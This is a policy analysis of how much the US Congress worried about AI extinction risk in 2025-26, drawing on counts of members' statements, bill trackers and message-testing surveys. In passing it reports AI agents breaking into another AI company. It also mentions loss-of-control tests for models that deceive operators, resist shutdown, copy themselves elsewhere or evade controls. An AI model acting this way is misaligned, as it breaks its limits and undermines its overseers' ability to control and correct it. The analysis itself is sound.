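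By June 2026 the U.S. Senate had taken no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill beyond referring it to Cruz's committee. But in September 2026 Sanders and Casar used much of the bill's wording to define superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has written a bill that is even harder to explain as a response to chatbots or layoffs. His office's page, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, describes the bill as dealing with the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. The page is undated, so the bill cannot be counted as evidence for 2025.

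Moran is the best example of a member whose questions led to legislation. In July 2026, he and Lieu introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Khanna, who had asked about outside testing in 2025, was citing "civilizational extinction risk" by September 2026 (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*). But more than a year had passed since the hearing, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company in the meantime. That attack may well be why Moran and Khanna acted when they did, but it cannot fully explain their actions, because both had shown an interest before it happened.

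## What statements and bills show when they are counted

The evidence so far comes from members each side would pick as its best examples. But the two sides also disagree about whether extinction was a real or negligible part of concern about AI in Congress as a whole. Testing this requires counting all members' statements and the bills they introduced.

### What 535 members said

One researcher used AI models to try to find out what every member of Congress thought about AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements and took notes on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a danger to humanity, and how far competition with China explained their position. A China score of 0 meant that the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 meant that China was one motive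 among others, and 100 meant that it was the only one. The researcher compared the scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. The work cost a few hundred dollars.

Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, or 28 percent of Congress. The researcher judged that roughly 20 of the rest took AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between left and right. The scores for worry about humanity's survival also looked mostly like noise, except that Democrats made up most of the members with the highest scores. Members of both parties talked about China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China.

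The researcher listed 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously, but someone can take AGI seriously without fearing it. According to the researcher's notes, five of the 21, all Republicans, worried only about losing a race with China: Rick Crawford, Brett Guthrie, Nancy Mace, Eric Burlison and Pete Ricketts. Mace, for example, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." The other 16 are 3 percent of the 535 members of Congress.

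The count of 16 may be too high. The notes describe Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as mostly concerned with China, and Chris Murphy, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Dan Crenshaw of Texas as only somewhat or possibly worried about safety. Without these five, the count falls to 11 members, or 2 percent of Congress. Eight are Democrats: Richard Blumenthal, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, Ted Lieu, Don Beyer, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda. The others are Bernie Sanders, an independent, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Nathaniel Moran. The two counts are about 4 and 3 percent of the 384 members with usable quotations.

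Some of the 11 were explicit. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress could not ignore the possibility of "the end of humanity" even if the chance were one in a thousand. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, said he had become much more worried over the previous five years. He compared the evolution of AI to that of living things, many of which survive by deception. Foster, Lieu and Beyer all have some technical background, which suggests that the technical argument mattered to a few members. But Beyer, who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, may have taken up the subject because he was already worried.

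The evidence for other names is weaker. The list quotes Hawley's line that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," which expresses a populist objection to the technology companies, not a fear of extinction. It quotes Blumenthal calling for urgent action without naming any danger. Both men belong on the list because they sponsored the risk evaluation bill, but these quotations would not justify including them. Crenshaw is there because he recorded a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023.

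A member's view is hard to reduce to a score. A scorer could reasonably put Westerman, for example, near either end of the scale. He said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, "but the cat's out of the bag" and the question was who would win. He seems to have feared AI but concluded that America should build it faster because it was inevitable, a belief senators had also shown in 2023.

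The researcher acknowledged these weaknesses, calling any summary of politicians' beliefs subjective and noisy and warning that their positions change constantly. AI had also written much of the code. The researcher checked quotations, found very few errors, and considered the scores reasonable but imprecise. The June 2025 House hearing offers a small independent test. Four members clearly raised fears of AI itself there, and the list includes Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran but omits Neal Dunn. Even if the list missed half of those who belonged on it, the broader count would rise only to about 6 percent.

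The list also mixes old and new statements, which is a bigger problem for the dispute about 2025. Lieu signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Blumenthal raised extinction in a hearing that summer. Only four of the 11 members on the strict list (Hawley, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Tokuda) have quotations that clearly date from 2025. The list is decent evidence that few members worried publicly about extinction, but it cannot show how many began to do so in 2025.

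### Sorting the year's bills

Bills are easier to count than beliefs because they have dates and sponsors. Steptoe's January 2026 tracker has 82 entries but covers 79 distinct bills, all introduced in 2025, because it lists the Senate versions of three House bills separately. The table counts each bill once, under the main harm it addresses, based on the tracker's short summaries. If a summary mentions several harms, the bill goes under the one its central requirement addresses. The last row covers bills that promote AI or address some other harm.

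| Main harm | Bills | Share of 79 |
|---|---|---|
| China and other security threats | 15 | 19% |
| Deepfakes and impersonation | 8 | 10% |
| Harm to minors | 6 | 8% |
| Job loss | 3 | 4% |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | 1% |
| Other harms, or none | 46 | 58% |

The last row is the largest because much of the AI legislation introduced in Congress expressed no alarm. The row includes bills to train small businesses, study liquid cooling for data centers and help the tax authorities detect fraud. It also includes several bills prompted by worries that neither view of 2025 covers in much detail, such as discrimination by algorithms, copyright, price fixing and the use of AI in Medicare.

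Ten of the 15 security bills concern China or other foreign adversaries. The remaining five deal with terrorism, the theft of advanced AI, and military research, training and cyber operations.

The only bill in the catastrophic-risk row is Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. A broader rule would count any bill that could plausibly reduce catastrophic risk, whatever else it did. That would raise the total to five by adding the bills on terrorists' use of AI and on the theft of advanced AI, a bill protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks's prizes for research on how models work. Counting the bills on minors just as broadly would add the AI LEAD Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, for a total of eight. Child safety leads catastrophic risk under both rules, but the ratio falls from 6:1 to 8:5 under the broader one.

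The choice of tracker matters just as much. The law firm Steptoe says its tracker is a selection. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, omits the Hawley–Blumenthal risk bill, the GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act. It lists no bill devoted to loss of control, but it includes one that Steptoe leaves out, on screening orders for synthetic DNA to guard against engineered pathogens. The institute sorts bills by purpose, and it puts the budget bill with the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws under "Mitigating Harms." It also lists 132 cosponsors for one Senate bill, although the Senate has only 100 members.

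A systematic search would reduce this problem but not remove it. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) searched state and federal bills for phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition," then filtered out those that mentioned the subject only in passing. They found 240 federal bills between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, a rate of more than 100 a year, so Steptoe's 79 are probably well short of the full number for 2025. They also excluded budget bills because these cover so many topics, which is sensible but would leave out the bill that caused the year's biggest congressional fight over AI.

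There is therefore no reliable count of all AI bills by the harm they address. Steptoe's list does support a rough ordering, with security well ahead, minors and deepfakes in the middle, and jobs and catastrophic risk near the bottom.

The dates of the bills are more informative than the totals about what changed in Congress during 2025. Four of the six bills on minors concern chatbots, and their sponsors introduced all four between September 4 and December 5. The three bills on jobs came in November and December. The China bills were spread evenly, with five in each half of the year. From September through December, members introduced seven bills on chatbots or jobs and one on catastrophic risk. This pattern is consistent with the near-term account, although eight bills are weak evidence of a trend.

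Those seven bills also came from a small group. Three Republicans led the four chatbot bills: Hawley, Jon Husted of Ohio and Erin Houchin of Indiana, who wrote two. Hawley also led one of the jobs bills, the only bill on catastrophic risk, and a bill to cut American AI off from China. He is the only member who appears in four of the table's five categories of harm. A count of bills partly measures how much legislation a few members produce, which may have little to do with what the other five hundred thought.

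The number of bills on a subject also does not predict which ones advance. By late January 2026, Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the House had passed four other bills on Steptoe's list. Two would help small businesses use AI, one would set up a trial of AI in consumer product safety, and one would require yearly assessments of how terrorists might use generative AI. None of the bills in the rows for minors, jobs or catastrophic risk had passed either chamber.

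### The race with China

The size of the security category suggests that the typical member of Congress may not fit either view of 2025. A member who gave AI little thought beyond competition with China would belong to neither camp.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute ranked the race with China first among Congress's concerns, ahead of the fight over state laws. He also noticed somewhat more interest in AI's benefits, though worries about misuse persisted. The researcher who had Claude study members' statements similarly described both parties as fixated on China. Their agreement carries some weight because they had different priorities. Thierer wanted lighter regulation, while the researcher worried that AI safety might become a partisan cause.

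But Thierer was reporting an impression and did not count anything. What members discuss at a hearing also depends on whom the committee invites. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 102 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Over the same period, industry's share rose from 13 to 37 percent, making it the largest group, while universities' share fell to 15 percent. Companies that want fewer rules have an interest in talking about China.

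Thierer was also writing before the Senate voted on the moratorium, Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot rules, and the parents testified, so his account describes Congress in the spring of 2025 better than in the autumn.

Rivalry with China can explain what the typical member talked about, but it explains much less about why members became more critical of AI. Members who want to win a technology race usually want the government to leave American companies alone, and many of the members who mentioned China most were defending the industry.

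Computer chips are an exception. Three of the ten China bills would limit what American chipmakers can sell abroad. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Florida Republican Brian Mast introduced in December, would require companies to get a license to export advanced chips to China and several other countries. The administration would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license, and Congress could block it. The bill would also end licenses already granted. American Action Forum lists 19 cosponsors for Mast's bill and one for Hawley's bill on AI-related layoffs. Republicans who wanted America to dominate AI were willing to take business away from American chipmakers. Concern about chatbots, jobs or extinction doesn't explain this, so an account of why Congress turned on parts of the industry also has to cover chip exports.

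Fear of China and fear of AI can also be hard to tell apart in a member's own words. In the official record of the June hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025), Krishnamoorthi warned about China's push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn." It is unclear whether he meant that China or the AGI would do the suppressing, and he may not have had a clear distinction in mind. Similarly, the researcher's notes describe Moran as both worried about safety and very focused on China. A count that assigns each member only one motive leaves out part of what these members said.

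### What the counts leave out

Counting bills probably exaggerates concern about children, since a child-safety bill is easy to sponsor and its text often exists already. Axios (2025) reported in April that members had reintroduced a handful of bills on AI and children's online safety that had gained momentum in the previous Congress. A reintroduced bill shows that its sponsor still cares about the subject, but it isn't evidence of new concern.

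The count also depends on which bills are treated as AI bills. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills that month on online harms to children, including harms from chatbots. Not all of them concern AI, but including them all would more than double the table's count of six bills on minors.

Counting statements may understate concern about extinction, because members may keep it to themselves for fear of sounding foolish. Sanders was defensive even when he took the idea seriously, saying that the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people may have thought. Dusty Johnson guessed that the June testimony had frightened many committee members, which suggests that more of them were worried than the four who said so, although some of that fear was about China.

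Members also discuss AI in meetings that get little public attention. A news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Min described a low-profile House roundtable in 2026. The report's headline mentioned "angst" and fears of "destruction," though members also spent some of the time on the war with Iran and on AI's energy use. The meeting came too late to count as evidence for 2025, but a web search for members' statements could easily miss conversations like it.

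Concern that members of Congress leave out of their statements can still appear in their bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's risk bill, for example, went further than their remarks announcing it. Provisions inside larger bills are harder to find. The annual defense policy act that Congress passed in December included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, but those rules do not appear in a list of AI bills.

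These gaps make the counts uncertain, but they do not justify assuming however many silent believers the extinction account needs. A private fear that never affects what a member says, sponsors or votes for has not gained influence in any useful sense. If three other members silently shared the fear for every one on the strict list of 11, the total would be 44, or about 8 percent of Congress.

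## The case that bundling helped

Few members of Congress openly worried about AI itself, so anyone who wanted Congress to guard against an AI catastrophe needed support from members who cared more about something else. One way to get it was to bundle catastrophic risk with harm to children and job loss. Stories about chatbots and layoffs could make voters care more about AI, members worried about those harms could supply the votes needed to address catastrophic risk, and some laws could reduce both kinds of danger. The evidence for these three claims is uneven.

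### Making AI matter to voters

In 2025 many people worried about AI when pollsters asked but did not treat it as a priority. In June, the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025) draws on this survey, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes it in more detail. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about AI's effects on their own lives, 60 percent were concerned about relationships and 57 percent about jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI. The survey took place two months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI.

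Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. A campaign could therefore raise AI's salience by connecting it to problems people already rank highly. They cite Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025 as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots.

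The timing fits the argument, but Google Trends shows only relative interest, so one very large peak makes everything else on the chart look flat. The paper acknowledges that search patterns are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting engagement. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little in August 2025, which the paper dismisses as a side effect of the suicide stories. If that is the cause, the rise is more encouraging for bundling than the paper suggests, because a scandal about chatbots led a few people to look for information about extinction.

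Polls show a smaller change. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported that concern about AI rose from 30 to 33 percent in a year, and that 49 percent of respondents expected significant job loss. The chatbot deaths moved senators to introduce bills within weeks, but apparently had not transformed public opinion by December. Concern about jobs kept growing. Gallup (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs than the year before, and that fewer trusted businesses to use AI responsibly (27 percent, down from 31).

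### Did fear of losing control fall?

Two accounts disagree about whether public concern over loss of control is falling. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it was holding steady at around 60 percent, citing the Seismic survey and a 2023 British government survey. In a 2026 essay urging campaigners to stop leading with extinction, a technology entrepreneur who had recently taken up AI safety wrote that Seismic had found a drop from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The survey he described matches the Seismic survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite in size and number of countries, so both accounts seem to rest on the same Seismic data.

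The steady 60 percent and the steep fall cannot both be right about the same question, so they most likely refer to different ones. A single survey from June 2025 cannot show a two-year fall, so the 67 percent must come from an earlier poll. A change in wording or in the countries covered could explain much of the difference. Neither finding is safe to rely on without two polls that asked comparable samples the same question.

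The two figures would also mean different things for campaigners. If 60 percent of people already feared losing control of AI, the problem was that they ranked other issues higher, and bundling might help with that. If the share had halved while experts were issuing prominent warnings, the warnings may have been failing. The fear had not disappeared by 2026. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on an international poll by Public First in which loss of human control was among the most common concerns, along with job loss and misuse. Many respondents described AI that "takes control." People therefore named both near-term and catastrophic dangers in the same survey.

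### The message test

An experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on which arguments move the public. They surveyed 1,063 people in the United States through online panels on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

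The researchers used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff) to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages from the set of 18, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest. On average, a respondent saw each message a little more than three times, alongside different messages.

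To see how the choices become scores, suppose ten people each see the same four messages once. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people pick it as strongest minus the number of times they pick it as weakest, all divided by the number of times they see it.

| Message about | Picked as strongest | Picked as weakest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = +0.4 |
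| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

Researchers often use more complex statistical models, but the principle is the same. When people are asked to rate each message from one to ten, many give everything a high rating, and MaxDiff avoids this problem by making them choose between messages.

In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average and messages about children came second. The three messages about children also had the most similar scores, so the wording mattered little for that theme. The theme of weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Respondents more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk ranked last.

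The paper's abstract goes further and calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics," but in the results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The result for weapons matters because an AI-aided biological or nuclear attack is also a catastrophic risk. Advocates could therefore talk about some mass-scale dangers without using their least popular message, and the popularity of security bills in Congress suggests that many members would listen.

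### What the test can and cannot show

MaxDiff scores are relative, because people must pick one strongest and one weakest message in each question. In the example above, the table would look the same whether all ten people were ready to call their senator after reading any of the four messages or none of them were. Extinction's last place therefore does not show that the subject leaves people unmoved, still less that it puts them off.

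The test also measured only what respondents said would make them act, not whether they did. The paper's focus groups suggest the two may differ. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and they often considered retraining their own responsibility. Jobs, the theme with the highest score, may therefore be a poor way to get people to call a senator.

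Three messages per theme are a small sample of what someone could say. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better wording might have raised the score for existential risk too, but that low score is harder to attribute to wording because theme mattered more than style in the test as a whole.

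The respondents were not members of Congress, who hear arguments from staff, experts and colleagues and can spend an hour with a witness rather than a few seconds reading a sentence. Averages also hide how strongly some people react. An argument that persuades only a few people, but persuades them strongly, may be useless for filling a town hall and still produce a committed sponsor, and one or two sponsors are enough to write a bill.

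The paper's results support the strategy its authors favor. Two of them, including Philip Trippenbach, work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public around AI's everyday effects. The paper says openly that parts of its case lack direct evidence. It suggests that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. The evidence for these tendencies comes from research on other subjects, and nobody had shown that they explain reactions to AI. One apparent counterexample is the 1983 film *The Day After*, which moved the public with a story of nuclear war. The paper's explanation is that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many could remember bombed cities, whereas AI takeover has no such precedent.

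The paper's audience groups are also weaker evidence than they look. Seismic sorted its respondents into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions, then selected five whose members worried about AI and tended to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these as audiences. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly but fear for their jobs, while "World Guardians" worry more about society and see AI as adding to existing dangers such as war. Seismic chose the groups for being worried and active, so those traits are not findings. The reported results of the message test also don't show how either group responded to its 18 messages.

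A British experiment from March 2026 supports the result on extinction but not the one on jobs. The Social Change Lab, a research organization, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On its index, according to the entrepreneur's essay, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Extinction came last in two studies that used different methods in different countries, so that finding is fairly solid for the general public. Which issue would motivate people most instead is less certain, and may depend on the country or on whether child safety is among the options.

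### Whether worries compete

Bundling would be self-defeating if people could only worry about one danger at a time. For years, critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that talk of extinction distracted the public from harms that AI was already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument step by step and identifies gaps in it. For example, the critics say that extinction talk increases investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and that more money could fund work on both present and future harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

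Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint with three survey experiments involving 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 3,000 split evenly between Britain and the United States, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, all on the same subject: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

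Reading about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. It did not reliably lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

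Supporters of a broad coalition have emphasized this result. The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it as an example of a general rule that people with one worry about AI tend to have others. Fabrizio Gilardi himself said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or,'" according to the University of Zurich.

But the experiments are only indirect evidence about bundling in Congress. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction risk reduces concern about immediate harms, while the worry about bundling is that chatbots and jobs will draw attention away from extinction risk. The two effects could differ, because immediate harms began as the stronger concern, and a few headlines might displace a weak concern more easily than a strong one. Participants also read about one kind of danger at a time, whereas a bundled message presents both. And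 they could worry about as many things as they liked, while a committee has time for only a few bills a year. The experiments make it less likely that ordinary people treat the two concerns as competing, but they cannot show whether senators do when they set an agenda.

### Allies and votes

Even if the public never came to care about extinction, members of Congress who worried about children or workers could still vote for measures that made a catastrophe less likely. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay from April 2026, gives the political case for seeking their help. It contrasts a protest outside Anthropic's office that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, with the much wider anger at AI companies over jobs, surveillance and data centers. It attributes the low turnout to the insularity of the AI safety community, which had long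 preferred private meetings with policymakers to public campaigning.

Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." He thought Congress would legislate on AI in any case, and that whichever organized groups took part would decide what the laws said. He traced the protesters' grievances to one cause, the accumulation of too much power by a few unaccountable investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and whose main concern is extinction, said that campaigners had to "take side roads to get to the destination." He wanted them to seek out parents and people who live near data centers.

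Anton Leicht objects that a movement campaigning on every AI issue would drop extinction from its bills. Transformer answers that extinction already ranked last among the public's concerns in every demographic group, so it might need a coalition to get a hearing. This seems to refer to the message test, which measured the appeal of messages rather than concern, and in which young adults were an exception. The essay's broader point still holds. A cause with a dozen supporters in Congress has little to lose by joining a coalition, as long as its allies want something that helps it.

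Three legislators pressed both kinds of concern. Within a few weeks in the autumn of 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to test the largest models for loss of control and another to keep minors off companion chatbots. Bernie Sanders's staff published their report on job losses that October. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley, and he later sponsored legislation against superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill months before that meeting, but Transformer describes Sanders as "the first to get there" and calls this natural because he has spent his career attacking unaccountable billionaires. That explanation also fits Hawley, who distrusted the companies before he took up loss of control.

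Hawley and Sanders fit the idea that concern about near-term harms leads members toward concern about catastrophic risk. Blumenthal fits it less well, because he was already talking about extinction and jobs together in 2023. If this pattern were common, sponsors of chatbot bills would often have sponsored bills on catastrophic risk too. Of the three Republicans who led the four chatbot bills on Steptoe's list for 2025, only Hawley did. Several other members who feared AI itself came to that fear in other ways. Ted Lieu, Bill Foster and Don Beyer had technical backgrounds. Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran raised the subject at a hearing about China, though Krishnamoorthi mentioned a chatbot first.

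Members of Congress did not have to worry about catastrophic risk, however, to cast votes that helped those who did. The best example is the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws. Senators who opposed it to protect children and musicians also preserved the states' power to regulate the most dangerous models. Advocates of catastrophic-risk laws could not have assembled that majority alone. Still, a mixed coalition can block a measure more easily than it can pass one.

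### Remedies that serve both

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the laws needed to prevent suicides linked to chatbots could also help prevent a catastrophe. They list mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability, transparency, and protection for whistleblowers. They reason that a government with the staff and legal powers for one purpose can use them for another. Whether a law can serve both purposes depends heavily on its details, as three bills from the autumn of 2025 show.

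| Bill | Main remedy | Use against harm to minors | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Age checks, a ban on companion chatbots for minors, criminal penalties | Direct | Almost none |
| AI LEAD Act | Lawsuits over defective AI | Direct, but after the injury | Some, up to the value of the developer's assets |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing of the largest models | Slight | Direct, but without a power to block a model that fails |

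The GUARD Act has the least overlap. Checking a user's age does not stop a model from helping an adult design a pathogen or from copying itself to another computer. The Judiciary Committee's limit on rulemaking under the act also rules out the gradual expansion that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. They give age restrictions on chatbots as an example of a shallow measure that could satisfy the public without addressing the larger danger.

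Liability overlaps more, because a developer that could lose a lawsuit over a teenager's death, or over a hospital that its AI agent had shut down, would have a reason to find out how its model behaves before selling it. Both kinds of lawsuit would also bring internal documents into court. But a developer can't lose more than its assets, which limits that incentive, so liability is a shared remedy only for small and medium-sized accidents, including some that might warn of worse ones.

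Child safety and loss of control call for different tests. In Common Sense Media's tests, researchers posed as 14-year-olds and mentioned suicide. Tests for loss of control would check whether a model deceives its operators or resists being shut down, and they need more computing power, secrecy and access to the model's weights. The two kinds of test have little in common except the legal authority to demand a product and examine it. That authority is still valuable, because it is what the industry resists most and because a law that granted it to protect children could later add other tests. But the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program would have covered only models above a very high computing threshold, so a companion app built on a smaller model could have escaped it.

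Incident reporting works similarly. One law could require a company to report both a chatbot that coached a child toward suicide and a model that evaded its controls, and a single office could look for patterns in the reports. Whether the law helped reduce catastrophic risk would depend on how it defined an incident. Hawley and Mark Warner's bill on layoffs also required reporting, but no one could tell from a quarterly count of lost jobs whether a system was safe. Whistleblower protection needs less tailoring to specific harms, because an engineer who sees her employer cut safety testing short may not know whether the result will be a harmed teenager or a much larger disaster.

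Keeping state laws in force is the most complete overlap, since it preserves protections against both kinds of harm.

Jobs led the message test, but the remedies for job loss have the least to do with catastrophe. A shorter work week or a tax on robots might slow the adoption of AI a little, but neither would make a powerful model easier to control. A campaign concerned mainly with catastrophic risk that chose its theme by popularity alone could therefore win the argument about AI and get laws that did nothing to reduce that risk. Child safety polled slightly worse but came with lawsuits and demands for testing, which makes it the better issue to bundle with catastrophic risk.

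The entrepreneur's essay cites a British precedent to support the hope that a narrow law will grow. After the death of Molly Russell, a girl to whom Instagram had recommended harmful content, a campaign about one child and one platform helped produce the Online Safety Act. Ministers have since added offenses to it and extended it to AI chatbots. The act has grown a good deal by covering more harms to individual users, but it still does not address a model that escapes its developer. Britain also has a regulator that can expand its work under an existing act, whereas Congress would have to create such a regulator.

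California is a closer comparison. In its 2025 session, the legislature passed the country's first law on companion chatbots and a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The governor had vetoed a stronger bill on the largest models the year before. Concern about children did not prevent the second law and may have made it easier to pass, though the legislature kept the two subjects in separate bills.

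## The case that bundling diluted catastrophic-risk advocacy

California could pass separate laws on companion chatbots and the largest AI models because its legislators did not have to choose between them. Bundling becomes risky when legislators must choose, for example when a negotiator can win only one concession. People who care mainly about catastrophic risk are then likely to lose, because their allies have more supporters and more popular causes.

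### Leicht's argument against a movement

Anton Leicht gave the most detailed warning in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wrote that arguments about loss of control had never created a large constituency by themselves, and that anyone who wanted a mass movement would have to recruit people through fear for their jobs, concern about environmental damage and inequality, and dislike of technology companies.

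Leicht's first objection is that nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, and the best guess changes with the technology. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or rules for every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would have been asking for something unworkable by 2025. A think tank can revise its proposals quickly, but members of a movement join for a particular demand and may see any change as a betrayal. His example is Britain's Leave campaign, which united people with very different grievances behind one demand but could not move them on to another cause after it won.

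Some movements do change their demands, because they can see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits as long as fewer people died. AI safety advocates have no comparable measure of progress. Leicht thinks an apparent victory might even do harm if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

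A movement has influence if it can promise votes in return for a specific policy. If its supporters want only "AI regulation," a senator can win their votes with a simpler bill that does little about catastrophic risk. Supporters without a clear safety policy to fight for will also drift toward concerns about bias, the environment or corporate power, and Leicht expected the 2028 election to encourage this.

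Finally, he feared that organizing would make real public support look fake. He credits spontaneous popular opposition, expressed through Bannon and Blackburn, with defeating the moratorium on state AI laws. If safety donors had spent the previous months organizing the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the angry phone calls as a paid campaign. Administration officials were already watching which groups took money from those donors.

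Leicht makes the moratorium's defeat sound more spontaneous than it was. Bannon's listeners called their senators because Mike Davis had told them to. In May 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) announced that it had led 77 organizations against the moratorium together with Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Cruz blamed outside interests on the night of the vote, but this didn't help him. The opponents could probably withstand the accusation because, regardless of who had organized them, they included real parents, musicians and governors.

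That explanation fits Leicht's recommendation for a variety of narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency. He praises Encode for combining youth advocacy with work on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers and artists. He therefore opposes a broad movement under the name of AI safety, but not every alliance.

Encode's work is broader than Leicht suggests. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, also worked on SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk from the largest models. So the group Leicht holds up as an example bundled both concerns itself, though in separate bills. This suggests that bundling is safer when people who understand catastrophic risk decide what to ask for.

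### What has happened since

Campaigners for a pause in AI development can answer the point about changing policies, because their demand is as simple as leaving the European Union and would not need rewriting for each new model. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Alys Key's November 2025 article in Transformer, quotes Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who says his group welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. But a simple demand only answers Leicht if a pause is the right policy, and few members of Congress have endorsed one. A law can also adapt without its supporters changing their slogan. For example, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers.

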